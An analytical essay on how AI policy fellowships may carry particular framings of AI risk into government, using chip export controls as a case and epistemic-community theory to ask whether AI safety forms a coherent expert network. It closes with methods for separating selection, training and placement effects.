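# How Fellowships and Training Programs Shape Which AI Risk Framings Reach Policymakers

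## Framings of AI risk and the programs that train policy staff

AI policy fellowships recruit people interested in artificial intelligence, teach them how governments deal with it, and place many of them in a legislator's office, a government agency or a think tank, often for about a year. Related courses offer the teaching without the placement. Many legislative offices have no staff who have worked with the technology, so a fellow may be the person the rest of the office asks about it. A fellow might also bring a view of what the AI problem is. Critics believe that some programs have spread one such view through government at the expense of others. Defenders answer that the programs fill a shortage of expertise and that their graduates hold differing views.

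A *framing* is a way of presenting an issue, and four framings of AI recur in policy debates. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single question, such as whether the United States should restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

### Chip exports under four framings

Developers need thousands of specialized processors to train a leading AI model, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Washington has restricted their export to China since October 2022, though its policy has wavered. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming denial (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). Allegations emerged in the autumn that a Singapore company had passed Nvidia chips on to China. On November 16, the administration tightened the rules again, requiring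 licenses for exports to Singapore and four other countries and barring Chinese firms from renting large quantities of the chips they are not allowed to buy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year.

Much of this argument uses the *competition framing*, which treats AI as a contest between states and falling behind as the main danger. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit. In this framing, the problem is a shrinking American lead, the cause is Chinese access to American hardware, and the obvious remedy is to cut that access.

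The *catastrophic-risk framing* concerns large-scale disasters, caused either by people losing control of an AI system or by someone using one to make, for example, a biological weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centers, and chips would report their location and could shut down if they crossed a forbidden border. These controls are meant chiefly to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, though they would also hinder smuggling to China. Because the aim is not to leave China without chips, the paper also recommends urging China to guard its own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more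 international version, in which a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would set the terms of export control.

In the *innovation framing* AI is a source of growth, and the thing to fear is premature or excessive regulation. When the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025, officials said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The remedy is lighter licensing and wide sales to friendly buyers. (The same announcement promised to keep the technology away from adversaries, so it is hardly a pure specimen. Few real documents are.)

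The *present-harms framing* is about injuries that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and lost work. It plays a small part in the debate over chip exports. Lawmakers have warned that the chips could strengthen Chinese surveillance, as Invezz's *Trump's Nvidia chip exports to China trigger backlash in Congress* (2026) notes, but they usually mention this alongside the Chinese military. Someone concerned with present harms would ask what the buyer plans to run on the chips and who would be harmed, and would ask the same about a police department in Ohio. Export licenses can address only part of that concern. The fuller remedy is rules on use and sometimes a refusal to build the system at all. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find this readiness to refuse in the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a well-known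 organization among critics of the industry.

### What a framing is

The usual definition of framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame an issue is to pick out certain parts of it and make them "more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember, so as to promote a particular understanding of it. A framing can do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, morally judge whoever is responsible, and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

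A framing's omissions matter about as much as its contents. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described one program as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same program as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Entman also warns that finding a framing in a text does not prove that it influenced the reader, and this caution applies to any claim about fellowships. People have ideas of their own, which a lecture or memo may not change.

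The list of four framings is a convenience, and it changes over time. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used three frames to study American AI policy in 2017–2019: innovation, competition and ethics. The ethics frame roughly matches present harms. Among 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter in those years, Schiff counted 417 that used the innovation frame, 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame. The study had no separate category for catastrophe, but Schiff notes in a footnote that an "AI safety" frame has since become more popular.

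### Why a framing is different from a position

It is tempting to read a person's framing off the policies they support. The chip debate shows why this fails.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended selling chips to China on competitive grounds. The argument is that if Chinese AI runs on American hardware, the United States keeps its leverage and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose customers. McGuire argues that the only sensible policy is to export no AI chips to China at all. Both men see the problem as America's position against China, but they recommend opposite policies. Entman describes the same pattern in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq immediately or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone in the news coverage proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The chip debate may be similarly narrow, since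 the disagreement between Sacks and McGuire does not include an agreement with China on joint limits.

The reverse happens too. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, observes that American chip controls are mostly about competition with China, yet also count as a safety measure for people who want to limit the spread of the most advanced systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the 2022 and 2023 controls as the beginnings of a "non-proliferation regime". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Khawam reports. (Khawam adds that AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would get the hardware, so motives are hard to separate here.)

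For tracing a fellowship's influence, an office's support for a chip bill is weak evidence of which framing its fellow brought, because concern about either proliferation or the race with China could lead someone to support it. The bill's details are stronger evidence. Someone worried about proliferation will want to know where every chip is, including those in friendly countries, while someone worried about the race may be content once China has fewer chips.

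### The safety and ethics camps

Arguments about AI fellowships usually concern two of the four framings. People often call those who work on catastrophic risk the "AI safety" camp and those who work on present harms the "AI ethics" camp, and treat the two as rivals.

The rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety researchers was some years old when it became widely visible in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers working to reduce the harms of AI objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected each side's complaints. Ethics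 researchers accused the safety camp of accepting industry hype and of being socially uniform. They also thought it was better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions, a complaint that connects the dispute to training programs. Safety researchers complained that the ethics camp dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of arguments, and some disputed that their own side had more resources.

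Politicians also joined the debate. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfake photographs were not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with them. The word "safety" had also come to mean different things in different documents. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, where safety includes protection from discrimination, with California's SB 1047, a bill about mass casualties and very large financial damage, which the governor later vetoed.

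There is a good case that the two-camp picture is too simple. Bristow and colleagues point out that the camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policy proposals, and that many views fit neither. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as safety research, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack, and that people should judge each project on its merits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But the ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers focused on anticipating the risks of future capabilities. The study used titles and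 abstracts, which are better evidence of what researchers study than of what they think of each other.

So the division fits individual researchers poorly, but it does reflect two continuing disagreements. One is factual, about how likely AI is to escape human control. The other is about priorities, and it matters most when time is short. A conference can add another session, but a Senate aide with an hour to prepare for a hearing will probably read only one briefing.

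### How a program supplies people to policy jobs

The *training pipeline* from applicant to policy job has five stages: recruitment, selection, teaching, placement and alumni contact. Dana, a hypothetical engineer, has spent five years building fraud-detection software for a bank.

Dana hears about a fellowship from a former colleague who follows AI policy newsletters. Recruitment of this kind leaves out people whose colleagues read other things. To be selected, she writes a short essay on an AI policy problem and talks to a panel of interviewers, who must have some idea of what makes a good answer. She then spends several weeks in sessions on how Congress works, how AI models work and what might go wrong with them. Whoever draws up the reading list decides how many of the four framings she encounters and which authors explain them.

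For her placement, Dana joins the staff of a senator who sits on the Banking Committee. This is her *host office*, where she takes instructions from the legislative director. She had hoped to work on fraud, but the office needs someone on chip exports, so she does that instead. When the year ends, she stays on the program's mailing list and hears about an agency job from another graduate. Two years later, she recommends a new fellow for her old position.

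Kiri Wagstaff's career followed roughly this course. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, went to Washington through a science and technology policy fellowship. In slides for a talk at the laboratory, Wagstaff (2026) lists a panel interview in August 2023 and a post as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024.

Dana's role differs from that of a lobbyist or a think tank. A lobbyist presses officials on behalf of a client or employer, and American law requires most professional lobbyists to register and disclose whom they work for. Dana answers to the senator, even if an outside organization pays her stipend, and that organization need not ask anything of her about any bill. A think tank publishes analysis under its own name, which an office can use or ignore. Staff who work inside government have an advantage over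 think tanks. A project outline from Rutgers (2024) on state legislators trained in science suggests that the most influential people in bringing research to policymakers may be those already working in government, because they have relationships and routine access.

Movement between industry and government raises a different worry, that an official will favor a past or future employer. Dana came from a bank and has not worked for an AI company. If she joins one after her fellowship, observers will find it hard to tell whether the fellowship or the prospect of that job shaped her advice.

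### Four levels of reach

If Dana does favor one framing, it could "reach" her senator in several senses, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

The least demanding is *attention*, which means the policymaker spends time on the issue as the framing presents it. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment, run with a think tank in late 2021, that sent varied emails about AI to about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the growing rivalry with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Engagement, measured as clicking a link or registering for or attending a webinar, was 30 percent higher for the stories than for emails that only introduced the organization. Stories about social harm did as well as those about economics and geopolitics.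 The experiment shows that legislators will look at either kind of story, but it does not show what they do next.

*Vocabulary* is a factor when an office starts using a framing's terms as its own. The Senate Banking Committee titled its hearing on export controls *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, which set the vocabulary before any witness spoke. Entman explains that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood.

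A framing reaches *draft text* when someone writes it into a bill, rule or official report. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. It would have frozen new licenses until the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". In a July summary of the bill, Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the strategy as a plan "to win the AI race against Communist China".

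The last is *decision*, which means a vote, a final rule, or the grant or refusal of a license. The January text of the same bill would have cancelled licenses issued under the Commerce Department's new H200 rule. By July, Banks was presenting the bill as a way to write that rule's controls into law. The victory strategy remained, but the policy on the H200 had changed. An earlier study by Schiff, *Looking through a policy window*, found a comparable gap for ethics. Its advocates had remarkable success in policy discussion but only partial success in the federal agenda, where officials added the advocates' concerns to an older strategy built around economic and geopolitical goals.

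A framing also doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the bill would require an assessment of how chip exports change other countries' surveillance capabilities. A staff member could add a clause like that even if the senator never gave a speech on surveillance. An aide in Dana's position spends much of her time on questions for hearings and comments on drafts, so she has the best chance of influencing vocabulary and draft text. When deciding how to vote, the senator also hears from party leaders, constituents and Nvidia.

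## What an epistemic community is, and whether AI safety is one

Dana, the hypothetical fellow in the senator's office, may have reached her view of AI on her own. But if fifty people in other offices learned the same view in the same program, and still trade advice, her memos are one of many ways that view reaches policymakers. Political scientists use the term *epistemic community*, from the Greek word for knowledge, for one kind of network that carries a shared understanding of a problem into government. Several writers have applied the term to AI safety.

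### Haas's definition

The standard definition of an epistemic community comes from Haas (1992), *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. It describes a network of professionals who have recognized expertise in some area and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members share four things. They share *principled beliefs*, the values that give them a reason to act. For example, the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer felt a duty to leave later generations an intact atmosphere. They share *causal beliefs*, in this case that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. They share *notions of validity*, agreed ways of telling good evidence from bad. And they share a *policy enterprise*, a set of problems to which they apply their skills because they think it will make people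 better off. For the ozone scientists, that meant getting rid of the chemicals.

Members of an epistemic community don't have to be natural scientists or be right. Haas wanted to know how much political influence such groups have, regardless of the quality of their advice. Someone can therefore call AI safety an epistemic community without judging whether its fears are sound.

### How experts' views get into government and stay there

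Haas explains the influence of these groups as a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. It starts when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis has shown that their old assumptions were wrong. Haas argues that under real uncertainty, leaders cannot fall back on self-interest as they normally would, because they cannot tell who their allies will be or which choice will help them stay in power.

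More data will not necessarily help. Suppose Dana's senator receives a table showing that a new AI model answers 20 percent more virology questions correctly than the last one. The senator still does not know whether the model makes a biological attack more likely, which step in building a weapon it would ease, or what rule would reduce the danger. According to Haas, officials need an account of how a process works, what else it affects, and what will probably follow from acting or waiting. Experts have to interpret the data to produce that account, and they bring their own view of the world to the interpretation.

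An official who accepts the experts' account also accepts its definition of the problem, its cause and often its remedy, which are most of the parts of a framing. Experts can also change what officials believe their own interests are, and can rule options out before anyone debates them. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

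Institutionalization makes experts' influence last. Experts who gain posts in an agency can build their views into its routines, and organizations seldom reconsider old choices unless something goes wrong. When Norway needed safety regulations for offshore oil rigs in the 1970s, its oil ministry applied the ones it had already used for tankers. The same thing could probably happen in a new AI office. Whoever writes its first questionnaire for developers may determine what the office asks them for years, even after that person leaves.

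### Interest groups, professions and movements

Haas sorts the groups that take part in policymaking by what their members have in common:

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Body of knowledge | Policy aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Profession or discipline | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
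| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but not a political purpose. A subgroup, such as Keynesians who keep pressing governments to adopt a particular set of projects, may be an epistemic community.

Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by what its members would do if new findings undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This test is demanding, because few people in any camp publicly withdraw from a debate. The source of someone's salary does not determine which kind of group they belong to. In the ozone dispute, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company stood by their findings even though these conflicted with its immediate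 economic needs.

An advocacy network relies on shared ideals. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives the example of "Free Tibet" activists, who act from moral conviction. They might consult a group of human rights lawyers, and those lawyers could be an epistemic community. A social movement also needs large numbers of ordinary people, which AI safety has mostly lacked. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that warned of the danger before it had built a coalition broad enough to turn public anxiety into political action.

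### Cross's revision

Mai'a Cross, a scholar of international relations, thinks epistemic communities range from weak to strong, and that much of the research after 1992 was mistaken to assume that one either exists or does not. Strong communities combine recognized expertise with internal cohesion. Cohesion comes mainly from professionalism, which Cross measures by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture, with no minimum required on any of the four.

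European Union military officers, for example, sometimes get firm instructions from their governments that conflict with a consensus the officers have already reached in Brussels. Cross found that senior officers in this position often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions aloud.

Cross's four measures come close to describing a good fellowship, which has competitive entry, shared coursework and regular dinners. But Cross says the link between cohesion and influence is a hypothesis, and testing it would require studying cohesive groups that failed as well as ones that succeeded. The officers also had an advantage that many experts lack, because their governments had given them a place in the policy discussions.

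Cross broadens Haas's account in two other ways. First, uncertainty is nearly constant in international affairs, so experts may influence policy gradually, without waiting for a crisis. Second, members can work in government, provided they do more together than their formal jobs require. A fellow working for a senator could therefore belong to an epistemic community.

### Criticisms, and the problem of showing cause

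Cross also collects objections to the concept. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think scholars overstate experts' influence by assuming experts have easy access to decision-makers. Krebs adds that leaders may defer to experts on technical matters, such as the consequences of pollution, while relying on other sources for the basic questions of international politics. Members of an epistemic community may also be pursuing their own careers or their country's interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts end up bargaining and joining coalitions like everyone else, in which case their knowledge may not be why they succeed. Dunlop also finds it unclear which of the four shared elements explains what a community wants. That uncertainty matters when a group has only two of the four.

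The hardest problem for anyone studying fellowships is establishing cause. As Haas acknowledges, an official who has already chosen a policy may look for experts to justify it, and can blame them if it fails. An observer would then see experts advising the government and their preferred policy in force, although the policy would have been the same without them. Officials may even assemble the community themselves, as the US government did when it first selected the arms-control experts whom Emanuel Adler studied. Haas replies that experts hired to justify a policy sometimes move policy toward their own goals, which is plausible but needs evidence in each case.

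Haas's method for showing that an epistemic community influenced policy is laborious. The researcher identifies the members, uses early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, and traces when they reached decision makers. The researcher then identifies a credible alternative policy that the community's influence ruled out, and looks for other explanations of what the officials did. The best evidence comes from comparing places where the community was active with places where it was not, and the years before it arrived with the years after.

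### The case that AI safety is an epistemic community

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the fullest case that AI safety is an epistemic community. Their study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, an issue of First Monday that was critical of the AI industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors' view that shaping discourse about AI is "itself a form of power".

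The researchers asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. Their mainly descriptive study examines four activities through which the community both gains members and produces knowledge. The first is running web forums and giving career advice online, which introduces newcomers to the ideas and then to the jobs. The second is forecasting, which here means estimating how and when advanced AI will arrive. The other two are safety research and prize competitions, in which a sponsor sets a question and pays for the best answers. These activities reinforce one another. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads its books and forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading the community's papers on how to make such models safer.

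Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into a coherent epistemic community. The groups shared an interest in existential risk, *effective altruism* (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and *longtermism* (the view that the far future has enormous moral importance). They add that because members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations, they will continue to influence the global discussion of AI.

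The account of how people enter the field is persuasive and directly relevant to fellowships, but the claim that they form a single community is less secure. Ahmed has said the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange collapsed in 2022. The people one committed donor chose to support are likely to be more alike than people across the whole field. The study also defines an epistemic community by shared values and methods of producing knowledge, while Haas would add shared causal beliefs and a common policy enterprise.

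Evidence of how a community sustains itself does not show that it changed any policy. Wang later cited the study to support a larger claim, that an epistemic culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quoted the same study more cautiously. Frazier wrote that the call for a moratorium on AI development had drawn headlines but had done nothing to slow the technology.

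### Testing AI safety against the four elements

Of Haas's four elements, AI safety comes closest to having shared principled beliefs. Nearly everyone in the field thinks preventing a catastrophe deserves far more effort than it gets. Frazier describes a mixture of computer scientists, law professors, effective altruists and employees of AI developers who share concerns more than motives, and doubts that anyone can define the group precisely. People in the field also disagree about its boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had to defend their broad definition of safety research, which covers any harm from AI, against the way safety researchers and organizations often talk.

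On causal beliefs the evidence is mixed. The best sign of unity comes from *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of online writing about AI risk. After the release of ChatGPT, the discussion moved toward more tangible dangers. This might have meant that the writers were splitting into camps, but most of them wrote about the full range of risks, and the whole group changed its emphasis together. (People who think the whole subject is misguided probably do not write much on such forums, so some of this agreement comes from who turns up.)

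People in the same discussion can still disagree widely about how a disaster would happen, how soon, and what would stop it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with safety experts, included a question as basic as what the first human-level AI would look like. The interviewer asked everyone a standard list of questions but took a more qualitative approach than earlier surveys, partly to reach ideas that were "too ill-defined or intuition-based" to fit those surveys' format. Safety researchers share a worry and a vocabulary, and many share a rough story about loss of control. But unlike the ozone scientists, who could point to a chemical reaction, they still dispute the steps in that story.

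Notions of validity are harder to judge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. They may have lost some of academia's strengths in the process. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behavior acceptable to people. Nine discussed their own limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. In this pilot, one person coded all the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent.

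Under Haas's definition, a group's members must agree among themselves on what counts as good evidence, but outsiders need not check their work. It is not clear that people in AI safety have reached such agreement. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for judging safety claims, and a field with settled standards would have less need of one. Outside checks still matter because the definition also requires recognized expertise, and an aide who cannot judge a technical claim may ask whether anyone independent has confirmed it.

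AI safety least fits the criterion of a common policy enterprise. Its members have backed a pause in development, chip licensing, testing by outside experts, and research inside the companies, and some of these proposals conflict. Ahmed has described the community as "very divided" on regulation. In May 2024, Frazier considered it an open question whether the community would settle on a specific agenda.

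On a strict reading, then, AI safety as a whole is not an epistemic community. It resembles economics in Haas's account, a wide field that contains smaller groups, each with a shared policy program. One such group might be the people who expect advanced AI to escape control, trust a particular set of tests to detect this, and want governments to make those tests compulsory. A group like this could be small and still qualify, since Haas found that the communities in his own journal issue were relatively small. Because the wider field has no single program, an observer who knows only that a fellow comes from "AI safety" can infer little about which policy the fellow will recommend.

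### Belfield's wider AI community

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the concept to a much larger group four years before Ahmed and colleagues did. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, included researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, mainly in the United States and Europe. The paper's list of the community's new institutions includes both a group on fairness in machine learning and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which belong to the two camps that later quarrelled.

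Belfield credited this community with several successes between 2013 and 2019. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, and the subject reached the agenda of a United Nations forum. Fifty researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean institute over its work with an arms company, and the institute soon clarified that it would not develop autonomous weapons. At Google, 3,000 employees opposed a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, and the company then declined to renew it.

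Belfield judged that the conditions Cross lists for expert influence were mostly favorable. The issue was new and uncertain, and members had access to senior people and had got involved before the terms of the debate were fixed. Cohesion was doubtful, particularly on military AI, where others had questioned whether the community agreed enough to have much effect. Belfield asked whether the community would stay united, and the public quarrel of March 2023 suggests that it did not stay united on which harms matter most.

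The same paper offers bargaining power as a rival explanation for some of these successes. AI specialists were scarce and expensive to replace, so they could harm an employer that ignored them. Google may have withdrawn from Project Maven more because of this power than because of anyone's expertise. Policy fellows have little bargaining power, because an office that dislikes Dana's advice can ignore her and take another fellow next year. If fellows do influence policy, they are more likely to do it through interpretation than through bargaining power.

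### Ethics researchers and advocates of light regulation

AI ethics fits the definition of an epistemic community about as well as AI safety does, but with different strengths. Its researchers share a commitment to justice and a concern with harms that have already happened. Many also share the causal belief that harm comes from the people and institutions that build and fund AI. Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics, applied this belief to the safety camp in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), where she accused effective altruism of driving the AI research agenda and setting off a race to spread harmful systems.

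The ethics researchers may have stronger evidence than safety researchers, because they can measure how often a system makes mistakes about different groups of people. Belfield counted such figures among the reasons why officials listened. But the ethics researchers' policy aims range from auditing a system to refusing to build it. The label also covers activists and critics whose authority is mainly moral and who better fit the description of an advocacy network. A small group of researchers who measure bias in hiring software and want mandatory audits could fully meet Haas's definition.

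Advocates of light regulation share a policy aim more clearly than either camp does: they want fewer and later rules. They also tend to value the freedom to build and to believe that early regulation slows growth. As a group, however, they lack an agreed body of knowledge. The coalition includes companies that would pay for compliance, investors, politicians and some scholars, and many of them would keep their position whatever the research found. In Haas's terms, most of the coalition is an interest group.

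A group that favors markets can still be an epistemic community. Cross cites a study by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis of experts on trade in services, who persuaded protectionist governments that opening this trade would benefit the public. Economists who study how rules affect new technologies could also be an epistemic community, provided they agree on how to measure the effect and would change their advice if the results were different. The same test must apply to people in AI safety, many of whom also have jobs and reputations that depend on the danger being real.

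### A cohort that disagrees

Suppose Dana's cohort has twelve fellows. They passed the same interviews, took the same course, and still have dinner together once a month. Dana worries about fraud. Marcus, who now works at an agency, worries about losing control of AI, and Ines, on a House committee, thinks the real danger is that China will pull ahead.

Under Haas's definition, the cohort is not an epistemic community. Its members share neither a causal account of what makes AI dangerous nor a policy goal, and training and friendship are not among the definition's four elements. Cross, who excludes political scientists at their annual conference because they have little agreement on policy, would probably reach the same conclusion for now. But the cohort is strong on selection, training and meetings, and Cross expects this kind of cohesion to help a group overcome its initial disagreements,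 so a dinner circle could become an epistemic community in a few years without anyone intending it.

A researcher could test this by comparing the advice the twelve give in their separate offices. If Ines and Dana begin to recommend Marcus's remedies and give his reasons, the group starts to fit Haas's term. If the twelve call each other for facts and contacts but still recommend different remedies, they are closer to a profession.

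A third possibility is that they come to agree only on evidence. All twelve might trust the same testing organizations and read the same newsletters because their course introduced them. Dana and Ines could then give opposite advice on a chip bill while relying on the same three experts. Counting how many advised for and against the bill would miss this, so the researcher would also have to look at whom they cite and call.

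## Selection, training, placement and alumni ties

Suppose the dinners did bring Dana's cohort together, and a survey found that most of the program's graduates now hold the catastrophic-risk framing. The program may have admitted people who already thought alike, or it may have changed their minds. It may also have changed something in government, either by getting graduates into offices that would otherwise have hired someone else or by keeping them in touch for years afterwards. A researcher could not tell from the survey which of these four effects occurred, and would need a different comparison to detect each one.

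| Effect | Definition | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | The part of a difference between graduates and others that existed before the program began | People admitted and people outside the program, before the first class |
| Training effect | The change in participants' beliefs or behavior that the program itself causes | Participants and similar people who did not take part, before and after the course |
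| Placement effect | The change in policy work from putting a graduate in a post instead of whoever would otherwise have filled it | Offices that received a graduate and similar offices that wanted one but did not get one |
| Alumni effect | Later influence through graduates who hire, advise and inform one another | Graduates' later hires, referrals and sources, and those of people in similar jobs outside the network |

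### An invented fellowship

All the figures in this example are invented. A fellowship attracts several hundred applicants, 40 percent of whom hold the catastrophic-risk framing. It admits 50 people. On the first day 70 percent of them (35 people) hold the framing, and when the course ends 80 percent (40 people) do. The gap between graduates and applicants is 40 percentage points, which divides as follows:

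80 − 40 = (70 − 40) + (80 − 70) = 30 + 10

Thirty points of the gap existed before the fellows were taught anything, so they reflect selection. Training accounts for at most ten. Attributing the whole gap to the course would overstate its effect at least fourfold.

A survey of graduates shows only that 80 percent hold the framing. The result would be the same whether the program admitted 40 people who already held it and taught them nothing, or admitted 20 and persuaded 20 more. Asking graduates what they used to think is less reliable than asking them before the program, since people may remember their old views as closer to their present ones. Figures such as the share of graduates working in policy have the same weakness, because they combine the program's effect with what its students would have done anyway.

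The interviewers may have produced the 30 points of selection without favoring the framing, if they rewarded experience with AI models and people who worry about catastrophe had more of it. Selection also begins before anyone applies. If only 10 percent of people qualified for these jobs hold the framing, a further 30 points come from differences in who heard about the fellowship and wanted to join.

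The course may not have caused even the ten-point increase. While the fellows were in class, a laboratory may have released an alarming new model that changed minds throughout the field. A researcher could check by following the applicants who narrowly missed admission. If 70 percent of them held the framing at the start and 76 percent at the end, six of the ten points would probably have come without the course, and the training effect would be four points, or two people out of 50. A program would need many cohorts to detect an effect that small. If the framing had instead become less common among the rejected applicants, the training effect would be more than ten points, because the course would have offset that decline among its fellows. Describing the effect as "at most ten" points therefore assumes that nothing else was making the fellows less likely to hold the framing.

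A lottery gives a better comparison group than narrowly rejected applicants, though they are a reasonable one. A program can admit everyone it thinks qualified, randomly choose who starts first, and put the rest on a waitlist. In its *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report*, the British government's Evaluation Task Force describes using such a waitlist for a course that prepares civil servants to teach evaluation methods. One of the two main outcomes was the size of each participant's network of evaluation contacts, so the design can also measure how alumni ties begin.

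The placement effect depends on whom the offices would have hired without the fellowship, which researchers can't observe. Suppose all 50 graduates go to different offices, so that 40 offices have an adviser who holds the framing. If the offices would otherwise have hired graduates of similar programs, 76 percent of whom hold it, 38 offices would have had such an adviser anyway, and the fellowship added two. If they would have hired ordinary legislative staff, 20 percent of whom hold it, the fellowship added 30, even though its graduates are the same in both cases.

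Without the fellow, an office might also have hired nobody, especially if an outside organization pays the fellow's stipend. The fellow's effect should then be compared with what the office would have done using its existing staff and lobbyists. And if Dana takes a post from someone who then finds a similar one in another Senate office, the senator's office changes more than the Senate as a whole. A program can therefore have a large placement effect without teaching its fellows anything, or a large training effect that makes little difference to the offices they join.

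### The Manne institute for federal judges

The best evidence that a short course can change official decisions comes from American courts. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course on subjects such as property rights, bargaining and regulation. The organizers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations, which made the institute controversial from its early years. It was still popular with judges appointed by both parties, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

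In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026), Ash, Chen and Naidu compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Using each judge as their own baseline removes fixed differences between judges. The comparison also excludes judges who never attended, who may have differed from those who did. When a judge attended was partly luck, because the institute admitted applicants in the order they applied and, for about a decade, had more applicants than places. Courts assign cases roughly at random, so judges who had taken the course heard a similar mix of cases to those who had not. Federal judges already have their jobs for life, so the placement effect hardly affects the comparison.

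The researchers first measured how closely the language of appeals court opinions matched the vocabulary of law and economics, with terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". In the years after the course, judges' use of such language rose by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions ordinarily differ). Before 1987, when the ideas were newer to the profession, the rise was about half a standard deviation. Statistical language did not increase, so the judges seem to have adopted the concepts of economics but not its methods.

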